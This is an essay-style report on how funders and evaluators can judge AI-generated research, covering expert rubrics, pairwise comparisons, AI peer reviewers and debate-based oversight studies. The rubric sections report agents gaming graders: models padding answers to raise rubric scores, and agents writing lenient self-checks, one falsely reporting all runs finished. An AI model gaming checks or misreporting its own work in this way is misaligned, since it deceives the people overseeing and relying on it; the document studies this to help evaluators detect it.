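Instead of paying for a trial, an evaluator can wait to see whether other researchers repeat the result or build on it. Replication by an independent team is strong evidence that a result is valid, especially if the team had no reason to want it to be true. It is weaker evidence of significance, because a trivial result can also be repeatable. A lack of replication is harder to interpret. Physicists ignored Rayleigh's hydrogen experiments because they did not believe them. Groups outside Moscow spent years failing to match a sapphire measurement that turned out to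 be right.

Uptake is more direct evidence of significance than a high score on a form, because a scientist who spends a year building on a result has given up other work to do it. But uptake partly reflects fashion and familiarity. Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas as less novel. Citation counts are weaker evidence than uptake, since authors also cite work they think is wrong, as some did with the supernova paper.

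Waiting for later work to show whether an idea was worth pursuing takes the least time in busy fields. Liu and colleagues generated 3,000 ideas from 30 papers in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings. For 407 of the ideas (14%), their AI labeller found no precedent in earlier papers but found a match in work that appeared after March 2026. The researchers behind that later work had not seen the AI's ideas, so the matches are evidence that the ideas were worth pursuing, but not that anyone had taken them up. Each of the 30 papers had been cited by at least 50 later ones, so matches would take longer to appear for most topics. An idea without a match may be worthless, or nobody may have reached it yet.

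A funder who waits to see whether other people take up an idea may lose the chance to make a difference. By the time they do, they may no longer need her money, and an idea that nobody funds may never attract anyone. The evidence she gets by waiting is also one-sided, because she sees what happened to the ideas that people pursued but not what the others would have produced.

Research agents may also make uptake harder to interpret. If agents can repeat or extend a paper for a few dollars, a long list of follow-up papers no longer shows that many specialists thought the paper was worth their time. An evaluator would then have to look at who chose to do the follow-up work and what they gave up to do it.

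## Collecting specialists' judgement as rubrics and comparisons

A funder who can't wait to see what other researchers do with an idea has to rely on what specialists think of it now. A specialist's report on one paper helps with one decision. She can also record part of what she knows in two forms that other people can reuse. They can use her preferences among a set of proposals to test an AI reviewer, and her rubric, a list of criteria fixed before grading, to score papers she will never read.

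### Comparing proposals in pairs

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to rate each one. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), panels of five people judged the same 612 pairs of images both ways. At least four of the five agreed on 66% of pairs when they compared the images directly, and on 53% when the researchers inferred their preferences from separate ratings. Research proposals may be different, but the result is a reason to ask for comparisons as well as ratings.

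Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked for both rubrics and comparisons to test whether language models share the research taste of people who work on AI safety. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's Fellows Program, which runs four-month safety projects. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. For each of 45 questions, the model then wrote 80 short proposals, and the team's software and an AI agent picked three, for a total of 135.

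Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged them, four to each proposal.

1. Each researcher read the three proposals on a question alone, scored them from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and ranked them, with ties allowed. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.
2. The four researchers split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
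3. Each researcher revised their scores and confidence.
4. The team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

The last step matters because two people who have just talked may agree only because one persuaded the other. The table shows how often researchers agreed with the other pair about two proposals on the same question. Guessing would produce 50% agreement.

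| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

After discussion, agreement rose only among researchers who were strongly confident. The 68% comes from just 58 comparisons, so the nine-point increase could easily be chance. Baig and colleagues' one other piece of evidence that discussion helped is that agreement was 57% when they averaged confident researchers' original scores with their partners' scores. The discussions may therefore have added something that averaging did not, but the 57% comes from only 44 comparisons.

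*Ideation Arena* (2026) also found low agreement. Its experts cast more than 6,000 votes on pairs of AI-generated research ideas and agreed about overall quality 56.8% of the time. The study counted a tie as half a vote for each side, so its figure is not strictly comparable with the agreement among these ten people.

The TASTE team recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. Confusing text explained 6%, and doubts about how well the proposals answered the question explained 5%. A conversation can clear up most of these. But in 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and ease of execution differently. One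 researcher defended a proposal as a simple and necessary first step, while her partner thought it lacked novelty, and they agreed to disagree.

### Keeping only the clear cases

Baig and colleagues wanted a test with dependable answers, so they kept a pair of proposals only if a researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. Since every proposal had a score, they could also compare proposals on different questions, which gave them many more pairs. The two-point rule raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals on the same question and from 64% to 79% for proposals on different questions.

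This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The team therefore capped each proposal at ten appearances, which reduced the set to 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the chosen preference in 77% of these.

That figure is an estimate because, for many pairs, nobody in the other discussion groups had scored both proposals, so the team compared scores from two different people. The same outside researcher had scored both proposals in only 50 of the 92 pairs, and agreement on those was 83%. Without the four proposals that appear most often, agreement was about 70%. The set also depends heavily on a few people, since one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences and the top two together supplied 65.

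Filtering raised agreement by removing contested cases. After discussion, the team had 285 same-question comparisons in which both researchers preferred one of the proposals. The confidence rule kept 58, and the two-point rule kept 18. An AI reviewer that did well on the remaining pairs would show that it can tell a clearly better proposal from a clearly worse one, but funders usually need help with close calls. They should keep the contested proposals on a separate list, because those on which confident specialists disagree may deserve a longer review.

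Confidence is also more useful for deciding which of a person's judgements to trust than for deciding which person to trust. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey in which 48 experts and 174 junior researchers rated research ideas and reported their confidence and their familiarity with the topic. The juniors reported less familiarity than the experts (2.81 out of 5 compared with 3.15) but almost the same confidence (3.46 compared with 3.50). A funder who collects specialists' preferences should ask for both confidence and familiarity.

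### What agreement and ten minutes can establish

Nobody has carried out the proposals in the TASTE set, so nobody knows which of them would have led to better research. Suppose that each of two researchers has an independent chance *p* of choosing the better proposal. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

An agreement rate of 77% is equally consistent with researchers being right 87% of the time and with their being right 13% of the time, for instance because they all learned the same mistaken idea about what works. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests whether models can anticipate the work a research community goes on to do, similarly warns that a proposal matching none of that work might still be a valuable direction the community missed.

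The researchers also had only 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. That is enough to understand a text of 250 words, but it leaves little time to look up earlier work or think through an experiment. Baig and colleagues had seen the limits of quick review in December 2025, when they entered two AI-written proposals in the Fellows Program's real selection round without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. The team attributes this partly to the limits of reviews that last at most half an hour and partly to models' ability to produce good proposals.

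In another test, researchers preferred AI-written proposals to human ones about half the time. Baig and colleagues attributed this mostly to noise, because the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time. An evaluator who hears that experts could not tell AI work from human work should ask how often the experts agreed with each other before concluding that the work was equally good.

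Even at this speed, the method takes a lot of researchers' time. With four people per proposal, the schedule adds up to about 90 hours, or roughly an hour for each pair in the final set.

### How the models compared

Baig and colleagues tested 19 language models on the 92 pairs. The models scored from 41% to 60%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and the best of 19 independent guessers would typically score close to 60%. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, which may be a sign of some real ability.

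The comparison with the researchers' 77% is not quite fair to the models, because the researchers had discussed the proposals and revised their scores. Before discussion, strongly confident researchers who scored two proposals at least two points apart agreed with the other pair of researchers 59% of the time when the proposals answered different questions, and 46% when they answered the same one. These figures suggest that the best models did about as well as researchers working alone, although they come from different sets of pairs. A more careful conclusion is that models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals with a partner.

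Some of the models' errors arose because they tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, against their instructions. When Fable 5 could see the questions, it was right on 69% of pairs that answered different questions but only 31% of pairs that answered the same one. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs.

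The team also asked those five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The models' answers had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' overall preferences, but almost no relation to the models' own overall preferences. The models may therefore have detected something the researchers valued but not factored it into their own preferences. An evaluator could ask a model about novelty separately and decide herself how much it should count.

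### Setting conditions before seeing the paper

An evaluator needs a standard to judge whether a proposal is good enough, because a preference between two proposals doesn't show whether either one is. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had scientists set a standard before they saw any agent's work. As mentioned earlier, most of the agents' papers in this study failed an integrity check.

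Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of American national laboratories, proposed follow-up studies to 15 of their own papers; as far as they knew, nobody had published these studies. They described each idea in two or three sentences and stated what a paper would have to do to succeed. Claude Opus 5 turned the notes for each study into a detailed task description and two rubrics, one for what the study had to establish and one for faults that would make it untrustworthy, such as numbers that do not match the logs. The scientists then reviewed the drafts line by line and made 112 edits.

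Nine agents each attempted all 15 studies. They received every condition in advance, so that a failure would reflect poor execution and not a hidden requirement. GPT-6 Astra then graded each paper four times, with access to its code and logs, and an item counted as passed only if the paper passed it in at least three of the four gradings. No paper met all of its conditions. GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents, came closest, passing 84% of the items about what its studies had to establish.

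The AI-written drafts helped bring out knowledge the scientists might not have thought to mention. One scientist saw that the draft allowed agents to use data from a folder called "NotConverged", and prohibited this because the folder's energies and forces were unreliable. This is relational tacit knowledge, which a specialist can state once something shows that it is missing. Another explained that "seeds" in one item meant random number seeds, since in laser physics a seed can also be a laser beam. Editing a draft probably has a drawback too, because people tend to correct what is in front of them and may not notice that a whole topic is missing.

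### Writing an item that an outsider can apply

One of the studies was about choosing where to take measurements in an experiment so that a computer can reconstruct the full pattern from as few measurements as possible. The draft defined success as an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions. Two graders reading the same results could disagree about what counted as an improvement and how many functions made a vast majority. The scientist replaced both phrases with numbers. The second version below uses those numbers and adds instructions for a grader from outside the field.

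| Version | Rubric item |
|---|---|
| Badly written | Does the new method improve on the older methods on the vast majority of the test functions? |
| Well written | Open the results file and answer two questions for each of the five test functions. Did the new method reach the final error of both older methods with half as many measurements or fewer? Was its error at least one standard deviation below both of theirs at most of the measurement budgets tested? Pass the paper if both answers are "yes" for four or more functions. If the file is missing, write "cannot tell". |

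A careful person can apply the second version without knowing why the scientist chose those numbers, because she has already decided which older methods make a fair comparison and how large a gain is worth having. If she chose badly, every grader will repeat her mistake. Precise thresholds can also be too rigid. On another study, the draft required an agent's method to cut a certain cost at least fivefold, and the scientist added partial credit for twofold and threefold savings.

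Requiring a paper to pass every item also means that small grading errors can change its overall grade. If a grader is right about each of 40 items 98% of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect paper would pass all 40 only 45% of the time. Lee and colleagues saw a similar problem when they had two AI graders each judge 52 papers four times. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on individual items, but it gave the same overall grade all four times to only 58% of papers, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator can reduce this risk by asking the specialist which items are essential and having a second person grade those.

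An evaluator who can't get a specialist to write a rubric might extract one from reports that specialists have already written. *RubricAtlas* (2026) does this by turning specific points in expert reports into general questions that could apply to other reports of the same type. The first author, a finance graduate student, checked 297 links between these questions and their sources and judged 78% faithful, 15% partly faithful and 7% unfaithful. About a fifth of the links had therefore lost or changed something before anyone used the questions to grade. The check was not independent, because the student worked on the project.

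### What the scientists noticed that the rubrics missed

To find out how much of the scientists' judgement the rubrics had captured, Lee and colleagues asked them to read three agent-written follow-ups to each of their papers, without knowing which agent had written which. The scientists said whether each follow-up had met the goal, what major weaknesses they would raise as reviewers, and how its quality and impact compared with the original's. The team split the answers into separate criticisms and checked whether any rubric item covered each one, and if so, whether the AI grader had reached the same verdict as the scientist.

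| What the scientists were judging | Criticisms | Covered by a rubric item | Covered, and the grader agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met the goal | 41 | 41 (100%) | 41 (100%) |
| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 125 (94%) | 104 (78%) |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 (75%) | 35 (48%) |

The percentages are shares of all the criticisms in each row. The grader agreed with the scientist on 83% of the major weaknesses that the rubrics covered. When the team averaged by paper, so that papers with many criticisms did not count for more, coverage of major weaknesses was 97% and agreement was 80%.

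The rubrics therefore caught most of what a reviewer would object to, including many points the scientists had not written them to catch. But the same people set the conditions and wrote the criticisms, so the high coverage partly reflects their own consistency. Another specialist might have raised other problems. The test also mainly measures whether the rubrics catch faults, because the study had no successful paper for checking whether they would wrongly fail good work.

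The AI grader matched fewer than half of the criticisms about quality and impact. One scientist complained that the papers told no story and did not "take the reader's hand and walk them through the findings". Another wrote that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new study. Two rubric items covered this point, and the grader passed both with high confidence because the paper compared its method with several earlier ones. The scientist accepted that the paper made these comparisons, but the comparisons did not explain why the new method was designed as it was.

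Lee and colleagues conclude that rubrics can check necessary conditions but that scientific merit still requires expert review. They point out that deciding whether a paper builds on earlier work or only cites it means judging the quality of an argument. A rubric could require a sentence linking each design choice to an earlier finding, but an agent could add such sentences after making its choices, and someone who knows the field would have to decide whether the links made sense.

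Other criteria are hard to write down for different reasons. A specialist may expect a method to fail because she has seen many like it fail, but be unable to state a rule that separates them from the ones that worked. The physicists who dismissed Rayleigh's hydrogen experiments could not name a fault in them, so they could not have written a rubric item that the paper would fail. The importance of a fault can also depend on the rest of the paper, but a rubric normally gives each item a fixed weight. For example, a small dataset may not matter in a study that finds a large, simple effect, but may invalidate one that compares many subgroups.

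The scientists in this study also chose all 15 questions themselves, and much of their taste went into that choice, so the rubrics didn't need to cover whether a question was worth asking. A funder's rubric for proposals that agents invent themselves would need to cover that too, and would probably capture less of what a specialist would say.

An evaluator can recover some of the criteria missing from a rubric. Lee and colleagues suggest turning the weaknesses that scientists notice in finished papers into new rubric items. The evaluator could have a specialist read the first two or three papers without the rubric, add whatever the rubric missed, and give the new version to other graders. She would need to regrade any papers already scored under the old version before comparing them with later ones.

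### Satisfying a rubric without doing good research

A rubric becomes less reliable once an agent works to score well on it. Many rubrics produce a single score by adding up the items a piece of work satisfies. In the version that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses, the score is

*R* = Σ *w<sub>k</sub>s<sub>k</sub>* / Σ *w<sub>k</sub>*,

where *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of item *k*, and *s<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the work satisfies the item and 0 if it does not. Suppose a focused paper satisfies six of ten equally weighted items and scores 0.6. An agent can add a superficial paragraph on each of the other four and score 1.0. The paper is now longer and harder to follow, but it loses nothing for that unless an item penalises it.

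This has happened when developers trained models on rubric scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an experiment with medical questions. After training, the share of rubric points that the model's answers covered rose by five percentage points. But its score for appropriateness, based on separate physicians' criteria that the researchers had kept out of training, fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting value. The trained model's answer to a question about a baby with a fever was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Two AI judges that saw the answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of the pairs and the other in nearly all.

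A more careful grader does not solve this problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trained model could win under a rubric that strong graders applied correctly, yet lose when similar graders compared whole answers. The rubric rewarded complete coverage but did little to penalise wordiness, irrelevance or factual errors. These experiments used ordinary questions and answers, so they don't show how often this happens in research papers. An agent could exploit a rubric the same way in most papers, though, because it can easily add a limitations section, an extra baseline or a paragraph on related work.

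The agents in Lee and colleagues' study had not trained on the rubrics, but they sometimes appeared to meet a requirement without actually meeting it. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of formulas at two settings, but its schedule omitted all four at one setting. It then built its completion check from the same schedule, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs finished when four planned runs had never started. A grader who looked only for a completion report would have passed the work. In another study, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed its targets, but wrote the paper anyway and checked that its records were complete. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found overly lenient self-checks in 58 of them.

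Developers have tried several ways to stop models from exploiting their graders. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weaknesses in the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* also measures how much a model exploits its grader, by having a stronger model from another company or family regrade the answers and counting the items that the first grader passed and the second rejected.

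A funder can adapt that last check by giving a specialist a random sample of the rubric items that the usual grader passed and asking which should have failed. If the specialist rejects eight out of 40, about a fifth of all the passes are probably wrong, and the funder can look at which items those errors cluster on. This check will not reveal faults that no rubric item covers. To find those, the funder needs the specialist to read at least one high-scoring paper from start to finish without the rubric and say whether they would build on it.

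## Using AI reviewers and debate

A language model can review a paper cheaply in minutes, and it has been trained on more of a field's literature than any funder could read. The programme officer needs to know whether it can supply the knowledge she lacks. The Times Higher Education opinion piece *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review* argues that it cannot, because a peer sees a paper as part of "a field’s live disputes, fashions and vulnerabilities" and a language model belongs to no field. If that is right, an AI reviewer has at best very broad primary source knowledge, and its blind spots will be much like the programme officer's.

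### Specialists' ratings of human and AI reviews

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, tested this on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, most of them from *Nature Communications*. The journals had published the referees' reports, and the authors had posted their pre-review manuscripts. Three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, received those manuscripts with any supplementary files and code. They could search the web, except the publisher's site, and make up to five criticisms per paper.

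The team also split the human reports into single criticisms. Forty-five scientists from matching subfields then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They first decided whether each criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. They rated the significance of correct criticisms from 0 to 2, and for those rated above 0, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

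| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance of correct criticisms | Enough evidence | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers' criticisms were wrong more often than the best human's, but more of their correct criticisms mattered. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human is statistically significant.

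Kim and colleagues consider the limit of five criticisms a stricter bar for the AI reviewers. The limit may also have helped them, because a reviewer with only five criticisms will leave out the typos, while a human referee can list everything. A larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms was useful, but the best human reviewers made about twice as many useful ones. Their reports received 544 ratings in the top category, and GPT-5.2's received 259.

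The ratings of correctness are also less certain than they look. Two scientists rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct. But they called most criticisms correct, so they would often have agreed by chance, and the kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.28. If both raters rejected criticisms equally often, these figures imply that when one called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only about a third of the time. Random disagreement would tend to make differences between reviewers look smaller, so it doesn't explain why the AI reviewers scored lower on correctness than the best human.

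### What the AI reviewers added and what they missed

About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms (plausible range 16% to 35%) matched nothing in the human reports. The scientists rated 82% of these new criticisms as correct, and 48% as also highly significant and well supported. An AI review contained about four criticisms, so it added roughly one new criticism that met all three standards for every two papers.

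The three AI reviewers together raised 59% of the human reviewers' best criticisms, so someone who relied on AI reviews alone would not hear of the other 41%.

Kim and colleagues sorted the scientists' comments into 16 recurring weaknesses of the AI reviewers. The most common, described in 54 of 260 comments, was ignorance of a subfield's norms. In one case, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle-physics paper for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. The criticism was accurate, but the scientist who rated it explained that the collaboration at CERN keeps such material internal and that nobody expects authors to release it. Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

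Another 37 comments described an AI reviewer saying that something was missing from a paper that contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution in China for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, but the paper included the correction, with its own equation and several lines of explanation. Kim and colleagues blame the amount of material the reviewers had to handle, since an agent that fills its context window summarises what it has read and can lose details.

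The programme officer could have caught the mistake about air pollution by searching the paper for the word "calibration", but not the one about particle physics, because she doesn't know what physicists at CERN usually publish. She therefore shares the AI reviewer's most common weakness, and may mistake the reviewer's severity for a specialist's.

The comments about strengths describe work that specialists often skip. The AI reviewers checked statistical assumptions, compared sections of a paper with one another and read the code. One reviewer noticed that a paper on quantum wavefunctions described its central formula differently in the text and in the algorithm, and the scientist who rated it admitted to rarely looking at code because it takes too long. Another 27 comments praised technical depth in the paper's own specialty, so these systems know something beyond the general rules of good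 method.

The team scored some of the three models' successors using an AI judge in place of the scientists. The test also measured what share of the best human criticisms each reviewer found. With up to five criticisms per paper, 94% of GPT-5.4's criticisms were good, but they covered only 27% of the human ones. Claude Opus 4.7 covered 39%, and 71% of its criticisms were good. When the team allowed GPT-5.4 up to 15 criticisms and made other changes to the system, its coverage rose to 42% and its criticisms were no less reliable. An evaluator should therefore not set a low limit on the number of criticisms she asks for.

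### Preferring a review does not make it correct

In late 2026 two Harvard researchers, Gary King and Steven Worthington, compared AI reviews with reports from rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review colleagues' drafts. Times Higher Education reports that they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had Claude Opus write a review to match each one. GPT-5.5 judged the AI review better in every pair. Three former editors of leading journals judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. If each editor judged all ten, 87% is 26 of 30 judgements, but those judgements cover only ten pairs of reviews.

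The political scientist Paul Musgrave raises a more serious objection than the small sample. He writes in *The Machine Starts* that the judges did not have the reviewed papers. They could see that a review was specific, well organised and polite, but not whether the paper had the faults the review described. The false complaint about air pollution would have done well in such a contest, because it describes a real bias in climate models and explains why that bias matters. Musgrave adds that the study could not separate a preference for a review's content from a preference for its style.

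AAAI-26, a large AI conference, provided an AI review for each of its 22,977 main-track submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 responses to an optional survey of authors, reviewers and committee members, who preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) add that respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria but also thought them more likely to contain technical errors. A specialist can still find such a review useful by discarding the parts that are wrong, but an outsider may not know which parts those are.

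To measure correctness, researchers need papers whose faults they already know. In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers each assessed reports of clinical trials into which researchers had inserted methodological errors, such as faulty randomisation, and found 27% of them. According to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California has given the test to 15 language models. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, and the weakest model found more than half. On 58 trials published in 2026, which older models could not have seen in training, the best model found 99%.

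This is much better evidence than a preference, although the comparison with human reviewers favors the models. Nobody had told the reviewers of 2008 to list every error, and many probably stopped once they had found a reason to reject the paper. GeekWeek quotes Nihar Shah, who studies peer review, as saying that a language model, by contrast, will not stop looking. The models also benefit from today's guidelines on clinical trials, some of which did not exist in 2008. The planted errors broke written rules of medical research, so a model that finds nearly all of them may still miss a fault that only practitioners know about. A high detection rate also doesn't show how often the model objects to sound work.

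### Matching a conference's decisions

Developers often report how well an AI reviewer predicts which papers a conference accepted. The AI Scientist includes a reviewer that writes five reviews using the NeurIPS guidelines, then combines them into a verdict, as a senior committee member would. Lu and colleagues checked its verdicts against real ICLR decisions and compared the results with those of the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which one committee's decisions were used as the standard for judging the other's.

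| | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected papers that it would accept | 17% | 52% |
| Accepted papers that it would reject | 52% | 17% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for accepted papers and one for rejected papers. The human reviewers were right on 48% of accepted papers and 83% of rejected ones, while the automated reviewer was right on 83% of accepted papers and 48% of rejected ones. Both therefore have a balanced accuracy of 65.5%, even though the automated reviewer accepts about half of the papers that a conference would turn down.

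Most agent-written papers may be poor, so suppose that an evaluator has a hundred of them and ten are good. At these rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 55, of which 47 are poor, while human reviewers would accept 20, of which 15 are poor. The automated reviewer's rejections would be more useful, because only about two of the 45 papers it rejected would be good. The evaluator could therefore use it to discard papers but not to endorse them, provided that rates measured on human-written papers also hold for agents' papers. Lu and colleagues used the automated reviewer to show that The AI Scientist's papers improve as the underlying models do. The trend may well be real, but the evidence for it comes from a reviewer that accepts many poor papers.

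Instructions can also change an AI reviewer's verdicts. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) had one model review 1,963 ICLR submissions in several roles. It matched the conference's decision on 71% of papers in a neutral role, 54% when told to be critical, and 47% when told to be permissive. When another agent combined all the roles' reviews and checked their factual claims, agreement rose to 82%, close to the average human reviewer's 84%. The human reviewers had an advantage, because the conference used their opinions to reach its decisions. The system was better at checking facts and covering the literature than at judging new methods and theory.

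An author can also raise an AI reviewer's score without improving the research. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model 60 ICLR submissions, each with its AI review, and a single instruction to rewrite the paper. The rewrites took no further human work and raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. Even before the rewrites, one AI reviewer gave an average score of 7.3 and another 6.1, compared with 4.3 from the human reviewers.

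Agents that revise their papers in response to an AI reviewer can improve the experiments as well as the prose. In *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an agent revised 30 ICLR papers, most of them rejected, over five rounds. It fixed 128 of 150 weaknesses in the experiments and their execution, but only two of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself, partly because it had been told not to change a paper's central contribution. Scores still rose, including those from a second AI reviewer whose comments the agent never saw. Much of that improvement may be genuine. But a funder who saw only the final score would not know that the main objection was to the paper's idea and had not been resolved, so she should ask for the first round of reviews as well as the last.

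### Why five AI reviewers are not five opinions

A cheap way to compensate for an unreliable AI review is to get several. As with Goldman's experts, this helps only if the reviewers make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared every pair of criticisms that two reviewers had made of the same paper. About 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers.

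Part of that gap comes from the length of the reviews. If two reviewers each make four criticisms and share two, then two of the 16 possible pairs match, or 12.5%. If they each make nine and still share two, about 2.5% of the 81 pairs match. But length doesn't explain the whole gap. Based on the average lengths in the study, each AI criticism had about 0.9 matches in another AI review, while each human criticism had about 0.3 in another human review.

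Agreement on a real fault is no bad thing. The damage comes from shared errors, and a standard formula shows how much. Suppose that each of *n* reviewers gives a score with an error of the same typical size, and that any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average error is then

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*,

where σ² is the variance of one reviewer's error. Independent reviewers would have an average error with a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal shows that the panel is worth

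*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent reviewers. With five reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5/3, or about 1.7.

| Correlation between errors | Two reviewers | Five reviewers | Twenty reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

However many reviewers she adds, the value can never exceed 1/*r*, which is two when *r* is 0.5. One AI reviewer and one equally accurate specialist would also have a value of two if their errors were unrelated.

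The figure of 0.5 is an assumption. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores, but correlated scores do not imply correlated errors, since two perfect reviewers would give identical scores. The low correlation with human scores does suggest that much of what the AI reviewers agree on is something the human reviewers did not see or value. Five reviews by the same model, as in The AI Scientist's reviewer, probably share more errors than reviews by models from different companies.

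The formula also covers only errors that vary from paper to paper. If every AI reviewer scores two points too high, the average of a thousand scores will also be two points too high. An evaluator can't rely on the reviewers' stated confidence to decide which to believe, either. In *can ai replace human paper reviewers*, a blog post on the Agents4Science conference, Anand reports that all 751 AI reviews gave the maximum confidence of five out of five, even when two reviews of the same paper reached opposite conclusions.

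She will do better to give each reviewer different material. One can have the code and logs, another the closest earlier papers, and a third only the paper's main claim and the data. They may still share a false belief about the field. Adding an AI reviewer to a human panel reduces diversity only slightly. In Kim and colleagues' study, AI and human criticisms matched in about 5% of pairs, compared with 3% for criticisms from two people.

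### Sandwiching and debate

A person can read a good AI review and still reach the wrong conclusion, so researchers test the person and the model together. In one approach, they choose questions that specialists can answer and non-specialists cannot, then give the non-specialists a model that knows more than they do but is unreliable. The researchers use the specialists' answers only to grade the result. This approach is called sandwiching because the model sits between the two groups.

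Bowman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions, some from exams in many subjects and some about long texts that participants had little time to read. People who could question an AI chat assistant did substantially better than people working alone, and also better than the assistant alone, so they must have rejected some of its wrong answers while accepting many of its right ones.

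In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that defending a false claim is harder than exposing it, so that the judge only has to follow the argument. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. When weaker language models judged, the figures were 76% and 48%.

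Later results were more mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models as judges. Debate worked better than having one model argue for an answer that might be wrong. It also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Debate did not reliably help on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge and debaters had the same information. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that people judged factual claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after advice from one.

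None of these four experiments tested open-ended research. The researchers knew the answer to each question in advance, and in the debates one side was right. In a dispute over whether a paper matters, there may be no right side. In Khan's experiment, a debater could also settle a point by quoting the story, but a dispute about research may depend on tacit knowledge that neither debater can quote. If both debaters are copies of one model, both may lack that knowledge.

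ReviewerToo comes closer to an argument about real papers. Sahu and colleagues had an AI agent play the author and reply to the reviews, and the AI reviewers could then respond once. They used F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, to measure how well the verdicts matched ICLR's decisions.

| Reviewer's role | Without the author's reply | With the author's reply |
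|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| Teacher, concerned with clarity | 68.2 | 63.0 |
| Experimentalist | 70.7 | 60.4 |

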